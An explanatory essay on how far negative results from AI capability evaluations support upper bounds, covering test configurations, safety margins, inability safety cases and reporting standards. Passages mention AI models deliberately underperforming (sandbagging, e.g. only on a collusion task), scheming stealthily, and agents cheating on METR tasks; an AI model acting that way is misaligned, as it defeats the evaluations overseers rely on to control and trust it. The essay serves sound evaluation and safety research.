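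The test no longer supports the bound if the deployed model has network access, which it lacked during the test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns of the same problem on a larger scale, when a system that passed an assessment under restricted access gains more powerful tools, different users or a new institutional setting. The simplest solution is to repeat the test with a network connection. If that is too risky, the evaluator can load an isolated machine with what the network would probably have supplied, such as every common library, an explanation of the terse step and the code from similar papers.

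Thirty failures on the better-equipped machine would support a 9.5% upper bound on the networked assistant's success rate, provided that the internet offers nothing more useful than what that machine has. The authors' finished code would be more useful, so the evaluator should search for it. The transcripts can also support extending the finding to the networked assistant. If the library was present in all 30 original attempts and the model always stopped at the terse step, network access would help only if it led to an explanation, a shortcut or more computing power.

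If the weights are published, there is no fixed deployment to compare with the test. Someone might fine-tune the model on a thousand successful reproductions, build a new kind of scaffold, or spend a hundred times as much on each attempt. The 30 failures would still be evidence about what happens when people run the plain loop on an isolated machine, but they would be very weak evidence that nobody will ever get the model to reproduce the paper.

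### Can testing set an upper bound?

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. A success proves that the model can do at least that much. After a failure, the evaluator has no principled way to know whether the search for a better setting was good enough, and the model might succeed with more training or a new scaffold. It might also learn a missing skill from what it reads during the task.

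Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound, but only on how badly particular models could score on a chosen measure of risk in a particular deployment. The measure might be the number of backdoors (hidden ways into a system) that a model inserts into a company's code each month. The evaluator tests the model on a similar task and replaces the real users with a "bounding adversary", such as a team of expert testers, that must be at least as dangerous as those users.

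The two positions overlap more than they seem to. Barnett and Thiergart concede that in misuse cases evaluators need to consider only what people could get from the model, and that evaluators could in principle assess this risk if they were better than attackers at getting it. But they doubt that evaluators are better in practice, and they think current evaluations are extremely likely to miss important threats or fail to bring out the model's full capabilities.

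Their best-known example, GPT-4 Turbo's much higher score with Project Naptime's tools and extra steps, supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. It shows how much a poor search can miss, but not that a thorough search would miss as much. A bound for one fixed configuration also doesn't depend on finding the best possible setting. Their argument is strongest against claims that state no range and claims about published weights.

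Redwood Research's argument depends on how the testers' labour and skill compare with the users', so it is not enough for each tester to be more skilled than each user. Suppose 100 testers each have a 1% chance of finding a prompt that works. The team would miss it 37% of the time. If 1,000 less skilled users each had a 0.3% chance, at least one would find it 95% of the time. Testers are therefore a more convincing substitute for users when few people attempt the harm, as with terrorism, than when millions of customers might try it.

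Testers may also have advantages that users lack, such as fine-tuning access or a version of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a bound that relies on these advantages holds only while the developer keeps the weights secure. An attacker who stole them would have the same options as the testers.

Both sides find it harder to set a bound on what a model can do when the danger comes from the model acting on its own. The evaluator then has to show that the model isn't holding back, either on purpose or out of habit. Redwood Research gives the example of a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains the model on five to bring out its full ability and tests it on the other five. If one of the test tasks is colluding with other models, and the model underperforms only on that task, the training would not correct the underperformance.

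Training a model on human examples might also make it do worse than it could, since its best strategy may not be a human one. On RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, for example, agents call the scoring function about eight times as often as people do. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify assuming that evaluators have elicited everything an autonomous system could do. Redwood Research treats this as an empirical question, and when it published its essay, it considered models incapable of targeted underperformance.

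### Safety margins and compute-equivalent gain

An evaluator who expects deployment to have advantages over the test can leave a safety margin by acting at a capability level below the dangerous one. Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and treated a threshold as reached if the model passed half of the tasks. Protective measures would therefore begin while the model still failed most attempts.

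To choose a margin, the evaluator needs an estimate of how much later improvements could add. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared methods for improving a finished model by converting each gain into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score once it has a new tool. If a model without the tool would need compute *C*′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is

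CEG = *C*′ / *C*.

In one case, a model wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second model chose the one most likely to be correct. This combination beat a model that had taken an estimated 26 times as much compute to train but did not use the second step, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26 times. Most of the methods surveyed had a gain above 5 and some had one above 20, although fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

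Suppose a developer estimates that a model would become dangerous with ten times as much training compute. A method with a gain of 5 would leave room for only another doubling. A second method with the same gain would take the model past the limit if the two gains multiplied, since 5 × 5 = 25. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combined gains would be smaller than the product, but didn't have enough data to find out.

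These figures are rough, and they describe models from 2023 and earlier. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other papers, which may have featured the tests where a method did best, and they considered some of their highest estimates implausible. The gain also depends heavily on the task, so a margin based on one kind of task may be far too small for another. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text, for example, gave an estimated gain of 5 on one set of mathematics problems and 1,700 on a harder one.

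For the invented model, the evaluator could express the margin in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In Starace's experiment, changing the scaffold multiplied one model's odds by up to about 3.6. If a new scaffold had the same effect here, the bound would rise from 9.5% to about 27%. That is still within the limit of a company that could accept a success rate of 30%, but the calculation assumes that a result from web-research questions applies to reproducing papers.

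This kind of margin can't account for a missing library. If the success rate is zero because the code can't run, multiplying the odds by any number leaves the rate at zero, but installing the library might raise it to 80%. Compute-equivalent gain has a similar limitation. Davidson and colleagues did not think it made sense to compare an agent with a larger model that had no tools, because no amount of training would let that model do tasks that require running code or browsing the web. Evaluators should remove such obstacles before the test rather than try to allow for them with a margin.

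### Safety cases that argue from inability

Developers can set out the whole inference in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition in which the argument concerns "a given application in a given operating environment", so a safety case has to specify the deployment.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a four-stage template that a developer might use to argue that a model is too weak at hacking to create an unacceptable risk. This argument from inability assumes no safeguards, so the model has to be incapable of the harm without them.

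1. The developer identifies the easiest ways in which the model could help cause serious harm. One example is helping a technically minded person with no security training to find weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
2. It chooses proxy tasks, such as capture-the-flag exercises, and a score that would show a dangerous level of help. In the example, this is the score of a cybersecurity apprentice working without the model.
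3. It defines the conditions of the test, which may include people working with the model as well as agents working alone.
4. It reports the results, with evidence that the testers brought out as much of the model's ability as the threat requires.

The template also lists defeaters, which are ways each step could fail. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly, or a hostile state might fine-tune the model on a private collection of security holes that the evaluators don't have. Goemans and colleagues suggest conservative thresholds to protect against such hidden advantages.

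Testing the easiest threats adds another inference, that a model that fails at simple attacks will also fail at harder ones. This inference is reasonable for people, who usually learn simple skills first, but less secure for AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that AI abilities are uneven compared with human ones. A model might fail an exercise that an apprentice finds easy and still be able to do part of an expert's work.

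Google DeepMind published an argument of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of its 2025 models. It argued that a model could cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled person and enough awareness of its own situation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show enough of either in DeepMind's tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports on an independent review that took six people about four person-months.

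The reviewers considered separately whether the tasks measured the right abilities, whether the model really did badly on them, and whether the results applied to deployment. They thought there was moderate evidence that the model lacked these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but weak evidence that it lacked them in deployment. They gave no probabilities because they found the necessary estimates too subjective.

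Much of the difficulty arose because DeepMind had not fully described the deployment. The reviewers could not tell whether "the AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffold, memory and tools. DeepMind's case covered "internal deployment", but DeepMind did not specify whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. Without this information, nobody could check whether the model had advantages in deployment that it lacked in the test.

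The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both were accidents in which nobody hid anything, so they don't show what a scheming model would do. But they show that a single change can cause great damage before ordinary oversight stops it. A model could therefore fail every stealth test and still be dangerous if it had access to a system where one change can do such damage.

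It is unclear whether DeepMind relied on the safety case when deciding to deploy the model or published the safety case only as research. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if it was only research. They also praised DeepMind for making an argument clear enough to criticise in detail.

### METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extended an earlier negative finding to the new model, partly because it found "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". The earlier finding was that modest development beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to lead to either of two dangers: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or AI that can obtain and defend the resources it needs to run without human control.

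The evidence for that premise was METR's own tests and written assurances from OpenAI. METR measured the new model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, close to GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes and in line with earlier progress. OpenAI's assurances covered things METR could not observe. For example, OpenAI said that training had not suppressed relevant capabilities and that the company did not rely on the model for critical safety work. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. If OpenAI had given the model much wider access inside the company, METR's tests alone might not have revealed it.

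METR also checked whether its own configuration was too weak. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget so far, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. This is good evidence that the token budget was large enough for these tasks.

The report also covered future models. METR estimated a range of growth rates from past OpenAI models and projected them forward from the new one. It moved the starting point back by 60 days in case OpenAI already had equally capable models in private. The 97.5th percentile of the projected time horizon for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR used 20 hours as a more cautious limit and judged that even this was too low for either danger.

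The size of the margin depends on how METR counts the results. Twenty hours is 7.4 times the central estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 3.4 times the upper end of its confidence interval, 5 hours 50 minutes. If METR had counted cheating as success and excluded seven faulty tasks, the upper end would have been 17.4 hours, which leaves almost no margin. METR argues that the cheating was clear enough to count these runs as failures, and that even the higher estimates were far from concerning.

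METR had little direct evidence about tasks longer than 20 hours. Agents attempted two such tasks, a stargazing guide and a text adventure game, five times each and always failed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made only two of the five attempts at each task, and an earlier version made the rest. Two failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 78%. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that even METR's later, larger collection had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it could not have used them to confirm that a new model was just below the 20-hour limit.

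Real work may be harder than METR's tasks, which would make it safer to infer that a model that fails the tasks would also fail at real work. METR notes that agents able to solve hour-long programming problems have made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. In early 2025, it found little or no productivity gain when experienced programmers used AI. These results support treating the test scores as a rough upper limit on real performance. But they come from earlier models, and tools made for a particular job could close some of the gap between test scores and real performance.

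### Low risk inferred from a weaker score

In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model and reports its safety tests, Anthropic determines that the model doesn't cross the company's threshold for automating AI research because it is less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This compares two models instead of two settings. The reasoning holds only if Mythos 5 is itself below the threshold, the evaluations cover the abilities that matter, and Anthropic drew out both models' abilities equally well. A scaffold that suits Mythos 5 better could make Sonnet 5 look weaker than it is.

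If a finding about a stronger model is wrong, a conclusion about weaker models that rests on it may also be wrong. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes a similar argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of Anthropic's entry-level researchers, and concluded that the risk from this model and any less capable one was very low. Most of the relevant tests were saturated (the model scored too near the top for them to show what it could not do), so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

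Staff who use a model in their daily work can judge it in conditions close to deployment, which a benchmark cannot reproduce. But they know only the ways of using it that they have tried. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, an essay critical of the Opus 4.6 system card, notes that one experimental scaffold produced a 427-fold speedup. A survey of people who had never used that scaffold could have missed that the model was capable of this.

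Anthropic has been more cautious when the tasks were in doubt. In a test of how well models run influence campaigns, a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without refusal training scored in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people. If simulated people are a poor guide to real ones, a low score would be inconclusive too, unless the simulated people are easier to manipulate. A model that couldn't influence them would then probably do no better with the public.

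### When a finding expires

Even a sound inference becomes less reliable with time. METR limited its conclusion to six months and to development without a major breakthrough. If a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular test will stay below the dangerous level. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case pointed out that the company is working to improve some of the abilities that the case relies on its models lacking. They recommended that a safety case describe what behaviour would make it invalid.

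A fixed model can also become more capable as people find better ways to use it. Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to estimate how fast these improvements accumulate and concluded that there was too little data. An evaluator therefore can't calculate a finding's expiry date from a safety margin alone. It is safer to set a date and also list events that would make the finding expire sooner. For the research assistant, these could include a new model version, network access, a larger budget, or a published scaffold that does well on similar papers.

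Goemans and colleagues propose that the developer monitor how people use the system, revise the safety case when circumstances change, and be able to take the model offline quickly. They warn that harm could happen faster than the developer can respond, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

Monitoring can also replace the inference with direct evidence. If customers of the research assistant made 59 independent attempts at the invented paper and all of them failed, the company could put an upper bound of just under 5% on the success rate in deployment without relying on the original test. This is reasonable for a research assistant, but for a dangerous capability the evidence could come too late, because the first success might be the attack the evaluator was trying to rule out.

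## What do reports say about the conditions of testing, and what should they say?

To judge whether a negative finding applies to a new deployment, readers need to know the configuration in which the model failed. Academic papers and developers' reports often omit parts of that configuration, and many papers also state conclusions much broader than what they tested.

### What academic papers disclose

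Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how often papers describe their test conditions. They searched a database of scholarly work for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mention language models, and found 112,303. Of these, 18,574 tested at least one named model and reported a numerical result. A language model read the title and abstract of every paper, and the full text of the 4,766 papers that had a machine-readable copy. The two authors independently coded a few hundred papers to check the model's work.

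| Detail | Share of full texts that state it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning mode was on, for models that have one | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools, for models that can use them | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applies to the model | 1.2% |

Reasoning mode lets a model work through a problem at length before it answers. When a paper doesn't mention tools, a reader can't tell whether the model failed with or without them. The share of papers that stated every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026, but none of the 789 papers on education and law did so.

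Even leading journals publish papers that omit details of how they tested a model. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit of 159 papers on medical uses of language models, in which 96.9% of the papers named the model version but only 6.3% stated whether the model had web access.

An estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI or language models in general instead of the model tested. This estimate corrects for mistakes by the language model that read the abstracts. It would be 50.2% or 58.6% if it relied on only one of the two human coders, depending on which. The odds that an abstract makes such a general claim rise by about 23% with each later year of publication.

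Gringras and Salahshoor describe a hypothetical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and older OpenAI model, without reasoning, tools or web search. The abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that AI fails at it. A doctor who reads either one could be misled, with no way of knowing that the study tested only one small model in one basic configuration.

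The tested models also tend to be weaker than the best ones available. Gringras and Salahshoor measured the gap using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points below the strongest model on the market at the time, about half the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

That figure is uncertain because most papers don't state when the tests took place. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that authors tested their models 180 days before publication unless the paper gave a date. The median gap would have been 14.84 points if they had assumed no delay, and 3.83 points if they had assumed a year. For the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model with a score on the index, the gap was 3.52 points. Many papers also named only "ChatGPT" without giving a version, and the main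 analysis treated these as tests of the old GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Even a large gap between the tested model and the frontier would not show that a paper's result is wrong, because a stronger model might have failed the same tasks. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the experiments, but they did check whether papers with negative conclusions tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. The difference was −0.29 points (95% confidence interval −0.79 to 0.20), so their audit provides no evidence that outdated models explain the negative findings in this literature.

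### How developers report zero successes

Developers' own reports are more relevant to decisions about dangerous capabilities. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) looked for a zero or near-zero result from each of eight developers in documents published since January 2025. Three of the selected results included a count, but the counts measure different things. The last column of the table gives the result of the formula for zero successes, assuming that attempts are independent.

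| Model | Result | What the total counts | 95% upper bound on the success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 0 of 10 | Attempts at one task | 25.9% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 | Reverse-engineering challenges, scored by pass@30 | 9.5% on each challenge, if each had 30 attempts |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 | Hacking challenges, with 5 to 30 attempts at each | Between 9.5% and 45.1%, depending on the challenge |

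Although "0 of 4" has the smallest total, it is the strongest evidence about any one challenge, because the model could try each challenge many times. It is weak evidence about reverse engineering in general. Even if Anthropic had drawn the four challenges at random from a larger set, the model might still be able to solve up to 53% of that set within 30 attempts each.

Another four developers gave no total number of tests for the selected claim. Amazon stated that Nova Premier stayed within its thresholds, xAI stated that Grok 4 performed below the level of professionals, and Meta stated that Llama 4 did not plausibly enable catastrophic harm. Microsoft reported that 0% of Phi-4-Mini's responses about self-harm were faulty, but did not say how it rounded. Zero faulty responses to 20 prompts would be consistent with a true rate of up to 14%, while zero in 2,000 would be consistent with a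 rate of at most 0.15%. If Microsoft rounded to the nearest whole number, "0%" could mean two faulty responses in 500.

Singh found no suitable document for Mistral. The sample can't show how common these practices are, because the selection rule favoured the earliest document that gave a count. A developer that left the total out of one claim may have given it elsewhere. All the selected documents date from 2025.

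Reports from 2026 also vary in what they leave out. Irregular gave the total number of hacking challenges for GPT-6 Astra but did not describe the safeguards or network access. Anthropic based its finding about Claude Sonnet 5 on a comparison with a stronger model, and its finding about Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a staff survey, so readers could not check either finding from success counts alone.

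### What reporting standards require

Regular tests for dangerous capabilities are a key part of companies' safety policies and of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But there was no widely used standard for describing such tests when McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They observed that reports often don't make clear whether a low score comes from the model's limits or from poor elicitation.

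STREAM has 28 criteria and applies to benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge. Under one of the most useful criteria for negative findings, a developer gets full credit only if it states what score would rule a capability out, justifies that score, and discloses whether it chose the score before or after the test. In an example by McCaslin and colleagues, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test would be strong evidence against expert skill at solving laboratory problems. Novices with a science degree score 60%, and the developer believes the test is much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model had the skill, and would call for more tests.

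The invented evaluator could also set such a rule, for example that fewer than two successes in 93 attempts would count as evidence that the success rate is below 5%. If the evaluator chose the rule only after seeing the results, a reader couldn't tell whether a different result would have led to the same conclusion.

Gringras and Salahshoor offer their own checklist, VERSIO-AI, for academic papers that test existing models. Version 1.2 has 13 items and is still open for comment. The table compares it with STREAM's summary checklist.

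| Information a reader needs | VERSIO-AI 1.2 | STREAM, version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact identifier | Exact version |
| Date of the test | Yes | No separate item |
| Scaffold and tools | Separate items for each | Part of the description of elicitation |
| Permissions | No separate item | No separate item |
| Safeguards active in the test | No separate item | Yes |
| Prompt | Prompting strategy | Part of the description of elicitation |
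| Budget | Reasoning effort or thinking budget | No separate item |
| Attempts | Number of runs per item | Number of runs, with a measure of uncertainty |
| Results in other settings | No separate item | Yes |
| What would overturn the conclusion | No separate item | Yes |

Neither checklist has a separate item for permissions, so a report on the invented test could cover every item and still omit that the machine had no network connection. A careful evaluator might mention it when describing the tools or the elicitation, but a reader could not count on that. VERSIO-AI's item on thinking budget may also not cover the limit on a whole attempt, which can matter more for an agent that works for hours.

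Gringras and Salahshoor propose that journals reject a paper without review if it omits any of three items: the exact model version, whether the paper claims to test a frontier model or a lesser one, and whether reasoning mode was on. They estimate that reporting all three takes about 500 characters. A separate specification for the checklist bases the decision on the model version and the evaluation date instead, and they have not yet reconciled the two rules. Under either rule, a paper about the invented test could pass without naming the scaffold, tools or budget.

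Other templates have similar gaps. *EvalCards* (2025) asks developers to name the benchmark, score, metric and prompting configuration for each capability, but none of these would show that a network connection was missing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a separate project that measures how completely the published record describes evaluations, acknowledges that any such template reflects a view of what counts as complete. If evaluators aim for a full score, they may stop paying attention to conditions the template omits.

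McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report can meet every STREAM criterion even if its evaluations have serious flaws, as long as it gives outsiders enough information to find them. They therefore warn against using a STREAM score to judge whether a model is safe.

STREAM also requires the information to be in a single document. If a benchmark's original paper gives scores for human experts but the developer's report omits them, the report doesn't meet the criterion. This matters when developers change a published test. OpenAI, for example, made a biology benchmark harder for its o3 model by turning the multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. Someone who looked up the original benchmark would find the multiple-choice format and human scores that may not be comparable.

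### The argument for disclosing the scaffold

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that scores on long tasks should not be used to compare models unless evaluators disclose the scaffold. The model sees only what the scaffold puts into its context, and the scaffold determines what happens when a tool fails or a reply is malformed. The paper concludes that a better model may make fewer mistakes but can't repair a scaffold that handles them badly.

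They claim more broadly that, for long tasks and models of similar strength, the choice of scaffold often affects scores at least as much as the choice of model. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in that scaffold. On a smaller set of software bugs, GPT-5 solved 46% in one scaffold and 12% in another.

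According to Zhang and colleagues, an experiment that varies both models and scaffolds and finds that the model matters more would refute the claim that the scaffold usually matters more. The study of SWE-Bench Pro V2 by Dan and colleagues comes close, since the model explained about four times as much of the variance as the scaffold and its interaction with the model. Defenders of the claim could reply that the three models were not of similar strength, because one was clearly weaker than the others. Still, the best controlled evidence on coding does not support the claim.

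Reports should disclose the scaffold even if most scaffolds give similar average scores, because a reader of one negative finding needs to know whether the scaffold could have caused that failure. A label such as "ReAct" would not reveal a rule like mini-SWE-agent's 30-second limit on commands. Publishing the scaffold's code is the most reliable way to disclose such rules, but a report should at least describe how the scaffold handles long conversations, failed commands and time limits.

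Zhang and colleagues accept comparisons that test every model in one disclosed scaffold, or that test every model in several and report how much each factor matters. Using one scaffold makes a ranking fairer, but it may not help with a negative finding. If the shared scaffold has no network access and the task needs a missing library, every model may fail, and readers could easily conclude that the task is beyond current AI. Testing several scaffolds would help only if they differed in whatever caused the failure.

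### Reasons to withhold details

Some details could help people cause harm. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) gives as examples information about particular pathogens, methods of building scaffolds, and weaknesses in safeguards. A developer that almost got dangerous help from a model with one scaffold would not want to publish that scaffold. Companies may also want to keep their elicitation methods from competitors.

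Much of what a reader needs is less sensitive than this. Knowing the number of attempts, the token limit, whether classifiers were on and whether the machine had internet access rarely helps an attacker. An exception is a report that success was still rising when the budget ran out, since an attacker could infer that a larger budget might work. Test questions are often sensitive, but STREAM allows a developer to black out the name of a pathogen and the steps of a procedure while still showing how difficult the question is.

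When details have to stay private, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer share them with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the public report. STREAM does not penalise a developer that does this. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers already share many details of their evaluations with such institutes.

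How useful such a statement is depends on what the independent body received. *Expanding External Access* sorts the information that developers could give outside evaluators into three levels:

- minimal disclosure includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the model's affordances;
- substantial disclosure adds the settings used when the model runs, and the tools and data it can reach, including arrangements that are not public;
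- comprehensive disclosure adds the design of the scaffold.

With minimal disclosure, an outside evaluator could learn that the invented machine had no network, but not that the scaffold cut off long commands. The evaluator would often need comprehensive disclosure to check a negative finding about an agent.

Even then, the public has to trust both the developer and the outside body. METR's review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, relied partly on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified. A statement is more convincing if the outside body describes what it did. "We reran ten attempts and read the transcripts" is much better evidence than "we received the documentation". Even a detailed statement is weaker than publication, because more readers might notice an explanation for the failures that both organisations missed.

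Cost is a more serious objection to some requirements than to others. Companies write these reports quickly to meet release dates, so McCaslin and colleagues tried to ask only for information that a rigorous evaluation already produces. They wrote sample answers and found that many criteria take only a few sentences to meet. Describing a configuration adds little work, but a developer that has run only one scaffold would have to pay for more tests to report results from a second.

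The strongest models are also expensive for academics to use. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that research funders pay for access and require full disclosure in return. They warn that without such support, only well-funded laboratories with close ties to industry may be able to test current models properly. But a small research group that can afford only an old or cheap model can still say so in the abstract.

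### Rewriting the invented finding

The invented evaluator's original conclusion was that the model cannot reproduce papers. The 30 attempts support a much narrower statement:

> Version 2.1 of the model failed all 30 attempts to reproduce the main result of one paper on image classification. It ran in a plain loop with a shell, no network access, and a budget of 2 million tokens per attempt. Its refusal training was active, but it never refused. If the attempts were independent, its success rate in this configuration is below 9.5%, with 95% confidence. The evaluator chose the number of attempts in advance and tried no other prompt, scaffold, tools or budget. The result does not cover other papers, machines with network access or larger budgets, so anyone who plans to use the model in those settings should test it there first.

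The sentence about choosing the number of attempts in advance is necessary because the bound depends on it. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the same formula for software that detects AI-written text, and it requires the number of tests to be fixed before anyone sees the results.

This statement is accurate but not very useful to a company that wants to run the model on a connected machine. It also doesn't explain why the model failed. If the transcripts show that a library was missing in 22 of the 30 attempts, the report should include that so the company knows what to change first.

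Suppose the evaluator then does the work that a stronger claim requires. The evaluator installs the missing library, corrects the scorer, and improves the prompt and two scaffolds on 30 other papers. The final test covers four configurations, with 59 attempts in each, and the model fails every time. The new statement could read:

> With 95% confidence, version 2.1 of the model succeeds in fewer than 5% of attempts to reproduce this paper in each of four configurations: a plain loop and a scaffold that plans before execution, each with and without network access. The model failed all 59 attempts in each configuration, with up to 10 million tokens per attempt and every library the paper's code needs. Before the test, the evaluator spent two weeks improving the prompt, the tools and both scaffolds on 30 other papers. In nearly every attempt, the model reached the same training step, which the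 paper describes tersely, within 2 million tokens and made no further progress. The finding does not cover prompts that explain this step, fine-tuned versions of the model, or other papers. The evaluator will repeat the test if the developer changes the model, if users get a larger budget, or if someone publishes a scaffold that does well on similar papers, and in any case within six months.

The claim that the success rate is below 5% in all four configurations needs no correction for multiple tests. If it were false, the rate would be 5% or more in at least one configuration, and the model would have had less than a 5% chance of failing all 59 attempts there. The evaluator's chance of wrongly making the claim is therefore less than 5%. A test of ten separate dangerous capabilities does need the correction, because the evaluator draws a separate conclusion from each result.

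The statement names two scaffolds because the evaluator tested only two. To extend it to every public scaffold, the evaluator would need an argument, for example that the model always gets stuck on the same step and that no public scaffold supplies the missing explanation. The evaluator should present this argument separately from the test results, so that a reader who knows of a public scaffold that does supply the explanation can reject the argument and still use the results.

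The tests needed to support the second statement could use up to 2.36 billion tokens, compared with 60 million for the original 30 attempts. An evaluator who can't run them should publish the narrower statement.

Many readers will see only the abstract, so the limits of the finding have to appear there too. One sentence is enough for the original test: "One model failed all 30 attempts to reproduce one paper, working offline in a basic scaffold with up to 2 million tokens per attempt."
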